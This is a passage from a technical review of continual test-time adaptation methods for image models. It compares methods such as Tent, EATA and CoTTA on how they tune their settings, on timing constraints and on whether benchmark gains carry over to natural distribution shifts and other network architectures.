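| Consistency | Those that give the most similar predictions for altered copies of an image |
| Neighbourhood density | Those that pack images with similar predictions most tightly together in feature space |
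| 100 labels | Those most accurate on 100 random test images |

The next table shows the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the source model scores 18.0 per cent. MEMO adapts to altered copies of a single image and then resets, so it carries nothing over to the next.

| Method | Source accuracy | Other dataset | Entropy | Consistency | Density | 100 labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
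| EATA | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| RMT, no replay | 28.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Tent | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| SAR | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| MEMO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

EATA ranks first when its hyperparameters are chosen by oracle selection. When they are taken from another dataset, it ranks last and is less accurate than the source model. MEMO's accuracy hardly depends on how its hyperparameters are chosen, because it adapts to each image separately and the damage from a bad setting doesn't carry over to the next image.

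Oracle selection, which uses labels to choose a method's settings, cannot produce a good result if none of the settings tried works well. On DomainNet-126, Tent, SAR and EATA all scored below the source model's 54.7 per cent, even with the best settings chosen this way.

### How each substitute fails

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy can select a collapsed model over a good one, because collapsed models are often very confident. Low entropy is even weaker evidence of correct predictions for Tent, which minimises entropy during adaptation.

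Consistency has a similar flaw, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. For AdaContrast, whose training already encourages consistent predictions, this rule led to settings with 3.9 per cent accuracy. Neighbourhood density can also favour a model that merges all the classes into one tight cluster. On CIFAR-100-C, the settings chosen this way gave Tent 40.8 per cent accuracy, well below the source model's 53.6 per cent.

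Cygert and colleagues noticed that consistency worked fairly well for entropy-based methods, and density for methods that train on altered copies. Matching the rule to the method usually came within a few points of the oracle. But they found this pairing by looking at results on the same datasets, and it failed in a longer test. When they repeated the ImageNet-R stream ten times, density picked settings for AdaContrast that gave 7.4 per cent accuracy.

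Settings from another dataset can fail because the datasets differ or because the new stream is longer. EATA's 14.6 per cent came from settings tuned on CIFAR-100-C. EATA's redundancy threshold may be partly responsible, since suitable values depend on the number of classes. On CIFAR-100-C repeated ten times, Tent scored 28.7 per cent with settings from ImageNet-C and 60.4 per cent with settings chosen by the oracle.

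Selecting by source accuracy was the safest rule that used no test labels. It separated collapsed runs from working ones, because a collapsed model also does badly on source images. But it doesn't detect useful adaptation, and it tends to favour models that barely change, because they keep their source accuracy. EATA did 7.1 points worse on ImageNet-C under this rule. The rule also needs labelled source images, which CTTA supposedly does without.

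The researchers measured the accuracy of all these rules by running every setting over the whole stream and choosing afterwards. A deployed system can't choose afterwards, so it would have to run all the candidates side by side, or test them on recorded images that may not resemble the ones it sees later. Switching between candidates during use is also risky. In one run of SAR on ImageNet-R, the consistency rule chose the best setting early on, then stayed with a setting whose accuracy was falling until about the 1,100th batch.

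### The value of 100 labels

With 100 labelled test images, the chosen settings were within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations of method and dataset. The largest shortfall was 3.7 points, for EATA on ImageNet-C.

A sample of 100 images is enough because the rule mainly has to avoid disastrous settings. At 31 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a setting with 31 per cent accuracy from one with 32, but either is easy to distinguish from a setting with 2 per cent.

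Settings from another dataset did at least as well as those chosen with the 100 labels in 17 of the 30 cases. Their wins were narrow, but their losses could be much larger, as with the 21.4 points EATA lost on ImageNet-C. Someone who can tune a system only once should give more weight to that loss than to the number of wins.

The random sample also came from the whole test set. An engineer labelling images before deployment could only sample conditions that had already occurred, so 100 labels from a foggy week might be less useful once it starts to snow.

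### Learning rates ten and fifty times higher

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* measures how much accuracy drops when the learning rate is much too high. It multiplies each method's default rate by 10 and by 50 and runs 20 loops of each dataset. A tenfold error is plausible, because the highest learning rate that Cygert and colleagues tried was 64 times the lowest. The table gives mean accuracy, including for versions with a fixed teacher, which keeps its source weights.

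| Method | CIFAR-10-C, default | × 10 | × 50 | ImageNet-C, default | × 10 | × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 40.4 | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 52.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 51.9 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 25.7 | 17.3 |
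| RoTTA | 82.3 | 80.6 | 28.9 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 32.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

At the higher learning rates, the original methods fell below the source model in eight of 12 cases. Using a fixed teacher usually reduced the losses, but those versions still fell below the source model in five cases. CoTTA's score on ImageNet-C, the best in the long-stream comparison at 52.8 per cent, dropped to 4.1 per cent when the learning rate rose tenfold.

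The experiment's default learning rate for PETAL was a tenth of the rate in PETAL's own paper, because the published rate often did badly on long streams. Multiplying the default by 10 restores the published rate, and accuracy on ImageNet-C drops from 36.8 to 0.4 per cent. The appendix of the paper reporting the experiment states that the learning-rate test excludes PETAL because its penalty becomes unstable at high rates, but the table includes it.

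Lowering the rate can also improve a method's score. On the simulated drive from day to night, CoTTA at its default rate did worse than the source model, but a rate 100 times lower raised its score from 50.9 to 61.5 per cent mIoU. The version with a fixed teacher scored 61.7 at that lower rate, so most of the fixed teacher's advantage on this stream came from CoTTA's high default rate.

The same paper compares default rates with rates tuned on ImageNet-C and rates tuned separately on each dataset. Both kinds of tuning use test labels. The entries are averages over 20 loops of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126.

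| Method | Default | Tuned on ImageNet-C | Tuned on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 47.2 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| CoTTA | 51.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 50.1 | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| RoTTA | 47.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

CoTTA is the best of the six methods when labels from every dataset are used to choose the learning rate, and the worst when only ImageNet-C labels are used. It fails almost entirely on CIFAR-10-C, where the transferred rate gave 11.2 per cent accuracy, probably because the rate was carried over without its optimiser. CoTTA's default is 0.01 with plain gradient descent on ImageNet-C and 0.001 with Adam on CIFAR-10-C, so using 0.01 with Adam would be the same tenfold increase as in the earlier table.

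CoTTA's restoration probability is just as hard to transfer. The best of the tested values was 0.1 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.00001 on DomainNet-126, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Tuning on separate corruptions doesn't always find settings that work well on the benchmark. The penalty strength that worked best for EATA on the four spare corruptions did worse than the default on CCC. RDumb's regular resets make it less sensitive to some settings. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 times the logarithm of the number of classes, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on every CCC level, but RDumb's did not.

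### Methods that use source data

The usual definition of CTTA rules out source data during use, but Maharana and colleagues note that several methods, including EATA, NOTE and DPCore, rely on a small amount of it. Others need information computed from the source data in advance.

| Method | What it needs besides the trained model and the stream |
|---|---|
| BN adaptation, Tent, CoTTA | Nothing |
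| EATA, official code | 2,000 clean images before the test |
| PeTTA | Feature statistics from the source data |
| RMT, no replay | Average source features for each class, and source images for a warm-up |
| RMT, with replay | The same, plus labelled source images during the test |

A method labelled "source-free" can still use a lot of source data. Cygert and colleagues apply the label to RMT without replay, but they computed the average features from 10 per cent of the original source data, or about 128,000 images for ImageNet.

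Stored statistics are less of a burden than stored images. A ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 features, so storing one average feature vector for each of 1,000 classes takes about 8 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the network. A developer could distribute these averages with the model, and they would reveal much less than the images. But someone who downloads a model without them would have to find suitable source data to compute them.

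Few papers test a method with and without source data, so it is seldom clear how much the data helps. RMT was tested both ways, and replaying source data lowered its single-order ImageNet-C error by 1.9 points. That is small compared with the improvement over the source model, but large enough to change the ranking of two similar methods.

### Two versions of EATA

EATA uses source data, although Niu and colleagues mark it as using none in their table of problem settings. Their algorithm takes a set of in-distribution images as input. Press and colleagues objected that the official code, which takes these images from ImageNet's clean validation set, contradicts the table. ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of the same photographs, so EATA's penalty depends on clean versions of some of the test images. The advantage is probably small, because the code uses no labels and reduces the 2,000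 images to one importance value per adjustable weight.

The version by Press and colleagues uses the first images of the stream instead, which is within the rules. But the penalty then preserves the source model's predictions on whichever corruption comes first, and on CCC-Hard nearly all of those predictions are wrong.

The two versions have the same name and formula, but a good result for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Press and colleagues did not report how much the change reduced accuracy. Cygert and colleagues gave EATA 2,000 source images, so their EATA results and the EATA results on CCC come from different versions.

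Using source data can be realistic. A car maker that trained its own model presumably still has the training images, and Cygert and colleagues recommend using source information to prevent collapse. But a comparison is unfair when one method has access to source data and the others don't.

### A stream that does not wait

In the standard protocol, the next batch arrives only after a method has finished adapting to the previous one, so a method that takes a minute per batch gets as many updates as one that takes a tenth of a second. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) instead let batches arrive at a constant rate, which by default equals the rate at which the unadapted source model processes them.

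Suppose a batch arrives every 40 milliseconds, which is the time the source model needs to process one, and an adaptation method needs 120. The method starts on batch 1 and finishes 120 milliseconds later, just as batch 4 arrives. In the meantime, a second copy of the network classifies batches 2 and 3 without learning from them. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images make 782 batches of 64 for each corruption, and the method adapts to 261 of them. If it needs 200 updates to reach its best accuracy, it will get there after about 600 of the 782 batches.

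The protocol divides the source model's speed by the method's speed and rounds up to a whole number, so a method 2.1 times slower than the source model adapts to every third batch. Under this protocol, Tent adapts to one batch in three, and TTAC-NQ, which aligns clusters of features, adapts to one in 12.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption. SHOT-IM is a variant of SHOT, a method from 2020.

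| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| BN adaptation, blended with training statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| TTAC-NQ | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |

The error rate of SAR, from 2023, is 3.7 points lower than SHOT's when the stream waits for each method to finish adapting, but 4.3 points higher when it doesn't. Without the wait, CoTTA also drops behind BN adaptation. According to the paper's text, BN adaptation overtakes SAR as well, but this doesn't match the error rates in the paper's own table. EATA ranks first in both settings, partly because it can reject unsuitable images after the forward pass and so avoid some of the time-consuming gradient calculations.

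SHOT even improves when it has less time to adapt. The effect is larger on ImageNet-R, where its error fell from 70.3 to 62.6 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the source model. Skipping batches evidently prevented some harmful updates.

Alfarra and colleagues saw the same effect on a continual stream that ran through all 15 corruptions and then clean images without a reset. SHOT, Tent and TTAC-NQ adapted poorly to later corruptions when the stream paused for each method to finish adapting. At constant speed they skipped many batches and became competitive with EATA and SAR. A time limit can make the test harder, but it also reduces the number of updates with which a slow method can damage the model. A good score at constant speed may therefore not predict performance on faster hardware, unless the learning rate or the number of updates is lowered to match.

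It is generous to assume that a small device can have a second copy of the network. Alfarra and colleagues also tested a version with one network, in which skipped batches receive random guesses. The method from the example would guess on two thirds of the images, so an accuracy of 45 per cent on the rest would become about 15 per cent overall. In this version, the error was 85.3 per cent for EATA, 87.0 for Tent and 92.6 for SAR, all worse than the source model without adaptation.

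### Tempora: deadlines, delays and budgets

Deployments limit time in different ways. A robot may have no use for a late prediction, while someone sorting holiday photographs can wait a moment. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measures time in milliseconds instead of multiples of the source model's speed, and uses three scores.

With hard deadlines, batches arrive at fixed intervals and a single network misses those that come while it is busy. If it serves a share α of the batches,

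score = α × accuracy on the batches served

The delay score counts every prediction, but a late one is worth less. Let λ be the normal processing time, d the extra wait and T the total waiting time at which a prediction loses half its value. Each batch's accuracy then counts with weight

1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

The budget score allows a fixed total of extra computing time. Once the method has used it up, the model stops adapting and classifies the remaining images as it is.

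Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and default settings. The table gives percentage scores for seven of them under the strictest version of each limit: a new batch every 39.9 milliseconds, predictions that lose half their value at 50 milliseconds, and a budget of one second for a stream that the source model takes about 31 seconds to process. NEO needs no gradients, and CMF is a gradient-based method from 2024.

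| Method | Milliseconds per batch | No time limit | Deadlines | Delay | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| BN adaptation | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
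| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Under the tightest deadline, Tent serves 41 per cent of the batches, close to the ratio of 39.9 to 97.1. The rounding in the earlier protocol would have cut this to a third. ETA is more accurate than BN adaptation on the batches it serves, at 45.6 per cent against 31.7 per cent. But because it serves only 41 per cent of the batches, it would need 75 per cent accuracy on them to match BN adaptation overall. SAR would need 149.5 per cent, so no improvement in its predictions would be enough.

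The gradient-based methods produce a prediction after about 41 milliseconds, almost as quickly as the source model. The delay comes from the weight update that follows, which is still running when the next batch arrives. A system with idle time between batches could run the update then, with little added delay.

Tent uses up its one second of extra time after about 18 batches, and its accuracy then falls to 0.1 per cent. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation statistics, which the frozen model has estimated from too few batches. SHOT-IM keeps the source model's statistics and avoids the fall. A real system could also keep recomputing the statistics for each batch, since BN adaptation adds only about a millisecond. The near-zero scores therefore reveal a problem with this way of freezing a model, but little about the value of 18 updates.

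Without a time limit, CMF had the highest accuracy on ten of the 15 corruptions and ETA on none. Across the 240 combinations of 16 time limits and 15 corruptions, ETA came first in 103 and CMF in only 29. The untimed ranking was a poor guide to the ranking under the tightest deadline, with an average rank correlation of −0.19. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the correlation rose to 0.97. By the paper's estimate, the tightest deadline corresponds to one graphics card handling about 53 video cameras at 30 frames a second, and the loosest to about 13, so whether the untimed ranking holds may depend on how many cameras share a card.

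Tempora resets every method between corruptions and mixes the classes evenly, so its results apply to continual streams only by inference. The processing times should carry over, since an update takes about as long whether or not a reset came before it, but the accuracies may not, because skipped updates could slow down both useful learning and collapse. Slowness should do more harm when each corruption is short. The standard CIFAR-10-C stream has 50 batches per corruption, so a method slow enough to update on only one batch in three would make only about 17 updates before the corruption changed.

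Some methods designed for continual streams are slower than that. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that processing 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images on one graphics card took 3.4 seconds for the source model, 27.7 for RoTTA, 40.7 for CoTTA and 508.4 for MEMO. CoTTA took about 12 times as long as the source model, so if images arrived as fast as the source model could process them, CoTTA could adapt to only five of the 50 batches in each corruption. MEMO would need an estimated 972 hours for one CCC run, at about two images a second.

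The leading methods changed again when Sreeram and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer with no powerful graphics card. They explain that ordinary processors are less optimised for gradient calculations. Memory can also be a constraint, particularly for methods that keep a second network, but a time score does not measure it. Press and colleagues spread CoTTA over two 12-gigabyte graphics cards, whereas one was enough for the other methods on a ResNet-50.

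Tuning without labels would also use up the time a benchmark allows. At the speeds Tempora reports, running ETA with 16 different settings side by side on one GPU would take about 1.6 seconds per batch, roughly 40 times as long as the source model needs.

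## Whether scores carry over to other models and natural shifts

Even a fairly tuned and timed score describes one network on one set of artificial corruptions. Anyone who infers from it that a method will help a deployed system relies on three premises:

1. The 15 corruptions are a good stand-in for the shifts that occur in use.
2. A gain on one network also appears on others.
3. The ranking of methods stays the same when the network or the shift changes.

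The third can fail even when the first two hold, because two methods may both beat the source model everywhere and still swap places.

### Synthetic corruptions and fixed models

Researchers doubted the first premise before the term CTTA existed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It called a shift natural if the test set contained only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone had altered the images to test robustness.

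More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so Taori and colleagues measured how far a model exceeds that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here ρ is the effective robustness, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with standard accuracy x would reach. Robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on the natural sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped only in some cases.

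They also define relative robustness, which is how much a treatment changes a model's accuracy on shifted data. For CTTA, this is the gain over the source model. Relative and effective robustness can have opposite signs. Models trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but among the ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

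All 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested were fixed. Training has to prepare a fixed model for a shift, whereas an adapting model can learn from the shifted images. The weak transfer they found is therefore a good reason not to assume that gains from adaptation transfer, but it does not prove that those gains fail to transfer.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) examines why some fixed models do well on the corruption benchmarks. Many of these models train on augmented images, which are randomly altered copies of the training photographs. In one experiment, networks trained with geometric changes such as shifts did much better on motion blur, although no training image had motion blur. The training procedure overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like a blur.

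Mintun and colleagues measured the similarity between an augmentation scheme and a corruption by the distance

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where f(a) is the average change that one sampled augmentation makes to a network's features, f̄(c) is the average change that the corruption makes, and the minimum runs over many samples. Smaller distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They then built new corruptions that lie far from the old ones in this feature space. Augmentation schemes that had done well on the original benchmark did markedly worse on these, though some kept part of their advantage.

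This objection does not apply directly to BN adaptation, which uses no augmentations. It applies more to CoTTA, which uses blurred and noisy copies of images, and to any method tuned on the 15 corruptions. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains an adapter on all 15 and tests it on the four spare corruptions, reversing the roles Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the two groups. The test is also fairly easy, because speckle noise resembles the noise corruptions used in training and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

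### A later defence of the corruptions

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They compared how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes scored on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a dataset of real photographs of bad driving conditions. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the synthetic scores explains.

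| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues call the synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy based on the first row, though they acknowledge the weak results for fog and night. Synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a weak indication of which weather it represents.

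Their result is compatible with that of Taori and colleagues. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better network tends to score higher on everything. Taori and colleagues controlled for general accuracy and found little correlation left. So synthetic corruptions can help someone choose between fixed networks even if robustness, as distinct from general accuracy, does not carry over.

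Agnihotri and colleagues used severity 3 because they considered severity 5 too strong for the task, but the standard CTTA stream uses only severity 5. They also tested fixed models, so their results don't show whether gains from adaptation on corrupted images predict gains on natural ones, which a CTTA user needs to know.

The results in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* allow a rough answer. Its 20-loop tests include ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and the drawings and paintings in DomainNet-126. The table shows the change in accuracy from the source model, in percentage points, with batches of 64. The source model scores 18.0 per cent on ImageNet-C, 36.2 per cent on ImageNet-R and 54.7 per cent on DomainNet-126.

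| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | +34.8 | +14.3 | −9.1 |
| EATA | +25.3 | +13.0 | +7.2 |
| RDumb | +23.7 | +11.3 | +4.3 |
| SAR | +21.9 | +11.1 | +4.5 |
| PeTTA | +18.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 |
| PETAL | +18.8 | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| BN adaptation | +13.4 | +3.4 | −0.3 |
| AdaContrast | +0.8 | −9.7 | +7.0 |
| RoTTA | −4.8 | +7.2 | −4.4 |
| Tent | −6.9 | +0.2 | −36.3 |

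The top four methods on ImageNet-C keep the same order on ImageNet-R, and the rank correlation over all ten methods is 0.85. Between ImageNet-C and DomainNet-126, the correlation is only 0.36, mainly because CoTTA falls from first to ninth and AdaContrast rises from eighth to second. ImageNet-R is the easier case because it uses the same network and a subset of the same classes, while DomainNet-126 has its own classes and source model.

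Most gains also shrink. BN adaptation gains 13.4 points on corrupted photographs but nothing on DomainNet-126. That makes sense if noise and fog mostly disturb the mean and spread of a network's activations, while a sketch also removes the textures the network uses to recognise an object.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Most published scores come from convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which stores no averages, so BN adaptation has nothing to replace and leaves the source model's predictions unchanged.

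Tent is less restricted because layer normalisation also has a learned scale and shift that it can update. By updating only these parameters, it gained more than 17 points on a ViT-Base with ordered classes. Its success on transformers depends partly on whether the programmer has configured it to update those layers.

Adaptation also lowers the driving scores of SegFormer, a transformer for segmentation. Over ten rounds of ACDC, Maharana and colleagues report an mIoU of 56.7 per cent for the source model, 55.3 for BN adaptation and 54.2 for Tent. (Wang and colleagues measured larger losses, of more than four points each.) SegFormer has one batch normalisation layer, and the harm from BN adaptation must come from replacing that layer's stored statistics with estimates from a single image. Maharana and colleagues attribute the losses to SegFormer's use of layer normalisation, and count the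 failure of such methods on transformers among the conclusions that hold on any benchmark. But if SegFormer had no batch normalisation, BN adaptation would score the same as the source model.

Other methods improve SegFormer on these real photographs, but by less than one might expect from the corruption benchmarks. The best method listed, Hybrid-TTA, scores 62.2 per cent, a gain of 5.5 points. On the night photographs it scores 45.5 per cent, against 40.3 for the source model.

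*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* makes a broader comparison, running four teacher-student methods on five more networks, again for 20 loops. The first column shows results on CIFAR-10-C and the others on ImageNet-C. Only the ResNeXt-50 has batch normalisation.

| Method | ResNet-26, group norm. | ResNeXt-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
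| Source model | 67.3 | 21.1 | 39.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| AdaContrast | 75.7 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| CoTTA | 57.0 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| RoTTA | 70.2 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| PETAL | 24.8 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 23.6 | 26.5 |

The four methods gain an average of 18.2 points on the ResNeXt-50, 1.9 on the ViT-B/16 and 0.4 on the ConvNeXt, but lose half a point on the Swin transformer. CoTTA doubles the ResNeXt-50's accuracy but doesn't improve the ConvNeXt's. Much of the difference between networks probably comes from repairing batch statistics, which only the ResNeXt-50 can benefit from. PETAL is the best of the four methods on the ViT-B/16 and the worst on three of the other networks.

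The experiment used test labels to choose each learning rate, which inflates these scores. However, it kept the other settings, which may suit the older networks better. Transformers can adapt despite the small gains here, since DPCore improved a ViT-Base by about 16 points on the standard ImageNet-C stream. The benefit depends on how well the method suits the network, and sometimes on the stream too. For example, EATA improved the ViT-B/16 on CIN-C but made it worse on CCC.

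### Vision-language models

CLIP is trained on captioned images and classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. In *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025), unadapted CLIP averages 57.2 per cent accuracy over four variants of ImageNet: a newly collected test set, artistic renditions, sketches, and ImageNet-A, which contains unusually hard photographs. TPT, which tunes the text prompt separately for each image, averages 60.8 per cent, with gains ranging from 1.9 points on sketches to 7.0 on ImageNet-A.

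These are four single shifts, and TPT resets after every image, so it cannot accumulate errors. Its gains are therefore not evidence of how CLIP would perform if it kept adapting through a changing stream.

The unadapted scores may matter more. Without adaptation, CLIP correctly classifies 74.0 per cent of ImageNet-R, while the best adapted ResNet-50 in the earlier table reaches 50.5 per cent. The two models differ in many ways besides their training data, but the gap is consistent with Taori and colleagues' finding that varied training data improves natural robustness more than special techniques do. For some systems, replacing the source model may help more than adapting it.

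Studies that test several networks often test them on different datasets. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a ViT on ImageNet-C, but CLIP on the two CIFAR sets, so a difference between CLIP and the others could come from either the model or the images.

### Two driving streams

Tests on natural shifts differ in whether the conditions change during a run, and only some of them are continual streams.

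| Test | Images | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| CLAD-C | Real driving scenes | Continual: five sequences, day and night |
| SHIFT-C | Simulated driving scenes | Continual: 14 combinations of weather and time of day |
| ACDC | Real driving scenes | Continual: four conditions, repeated |
| Potpourri | Corrupted photographs, renditions, sketches, hard photographs | Mixed within each batch; the mixture does not change |
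| Facial expressions | Real faces from three datasets | Single shifts |
| EEG | Brain recordings | Single shifts |

The first two, CLAD-C and SHIFT-C, come from *AR-TTA*. CLAD-C is a continual-learning benchmark with natural changes in weather, light and traffic. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on its first sequence and let each method adapt through the remaining five. For SHIFT-C, they trained on clear daytime scenes from a simulator, then had each method adapt to scenes in other weather, at dusk and at night. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10-C results are for a WideResNet-28.

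| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 81.7 | 93.4 |
| BN adaptation | 75.0 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 76.7 | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 78.2 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| SAR | 75.2 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| CoTTA | 75.7 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| AR-TTA | 79.1 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

The source model ranks last on CIFAR-10-C but second on both driving streams, CLAD-C and SHIFT-C. Every adaptation method except AR-TTA scores below it, by about ten points or more on CLAD-C and at least seven on SHIFT-C. The source model's reported average on CIFAR-10-C is 56.5 per cent, which agrees with other papers, although its printed accuracies on the separate corruptions average 72.4 per cent.

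*AR-TTA* concludes that artificial corruptions predict practical performance poorly. The results support that conclusion for these methods, but unrealistic pixels are probably not the cause, because the methods also fail on SHIFT-C, which is itself artificial. Both driving streams have small batches, related neighbouring frames and shifts that the source model already handles well, which may explain the failures. On CLAD-C, BN adaptation loses 15.1 points in the daytime sequences, where the source model is strong, and only 3.5 at night.

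EATA and SAR match BN adaptation's mean accuracy on CLAD-C, so the damage there seems to come from the batch statistics and hardly at all from learning. AR-TTA blends the stored statistics φₛ with those of the current batch φₜ:

φ = (1 − β) φₛ + β φₜ, where β rises with 1 − exp(−γD)

D measures how far the batch statistics are from the previous estimate, and γ sets the sensitivity. When D is small, β stays near zero and the network keeps its stored statistics. β also follows a moving average, which limits the influence of one odd batch. Adding this rule to a teacher-student method raised accuracy on CLAD-C from 70.6 to 82.2 per cent, while replaying labelled source images and blending them with the test images added only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10-C, the rule added 0.4 points and the source images added 3.1. A designer who tested only on CIFAR-10-C could easily have left out the rule, even though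 it helped most on CLAD-C's driving images.

On SHIFT-C, CoTTA and Tent also scored well below BN adaptation, so training at test time did further harm. In fog at night, CoTTA scored 64.9 per cent and the source model 90.0.

### The Potpourri mixtures

*MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines corrupted and natural images in one test, Potpourri. It mixes ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and each batch of 64 can contain images from all four. Potpourri+ adds clean ImageNet photographs. The MoETTA method keeps several sets of normalisation parameters and picks one for each image. BECoTTA also uses several small modules, but it was designed for continual streams.

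| Method | ViT-B/16, corruptions only | ViT-B/16, Potpourri | ConvNeXt-B, corruptions only | ConvNeXt-B, Potpourri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.5 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 53.9 |
| Tent | 63.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| EATA | 64.3 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| CoTTA | 60.5 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| SAR | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| BECoTTA | 61.6 | 59.1 | 50.2 | 28.3 |
| MoETTA | 67.2 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 65.7 |

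Changing the network affects the ranking more than adding the natural images does. BECoTTA gains 4.9 points on Potpourri with the transformer but loses 25.6 with the ConvNeXt, where its standard deviation over three runs is 20.5 points. EATA and MoETTA improve both networks by similar amounts.

The natural images, however, are a small part of the mixture. The three natural sets have about 88,000 images in total, and the full ImageNet-C at one severity has 750,000, so corrupted photographs would make up about 90 per cent of Potpourri if Fan and colleagues used every image. The accuracies suggest they did. If every image was used, the unadapted transformer's results on the two versions imply 85 per cent accuracy on the clean photographs, which is normal for a strong ViT.

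If adding natural images leaves accuracy on the corrupted ones unchanged, the same arithmetic implies that the transformer is right on roughly 43 per cent of the natural images without adaptation, 42 with Tent, 43 with EATA and 47 with MoETTA. Tent's gain of nearly seven points on Potpourri could therefore come entirely from the corrupted photographs. Separate scores for the four sources would show whether it does.

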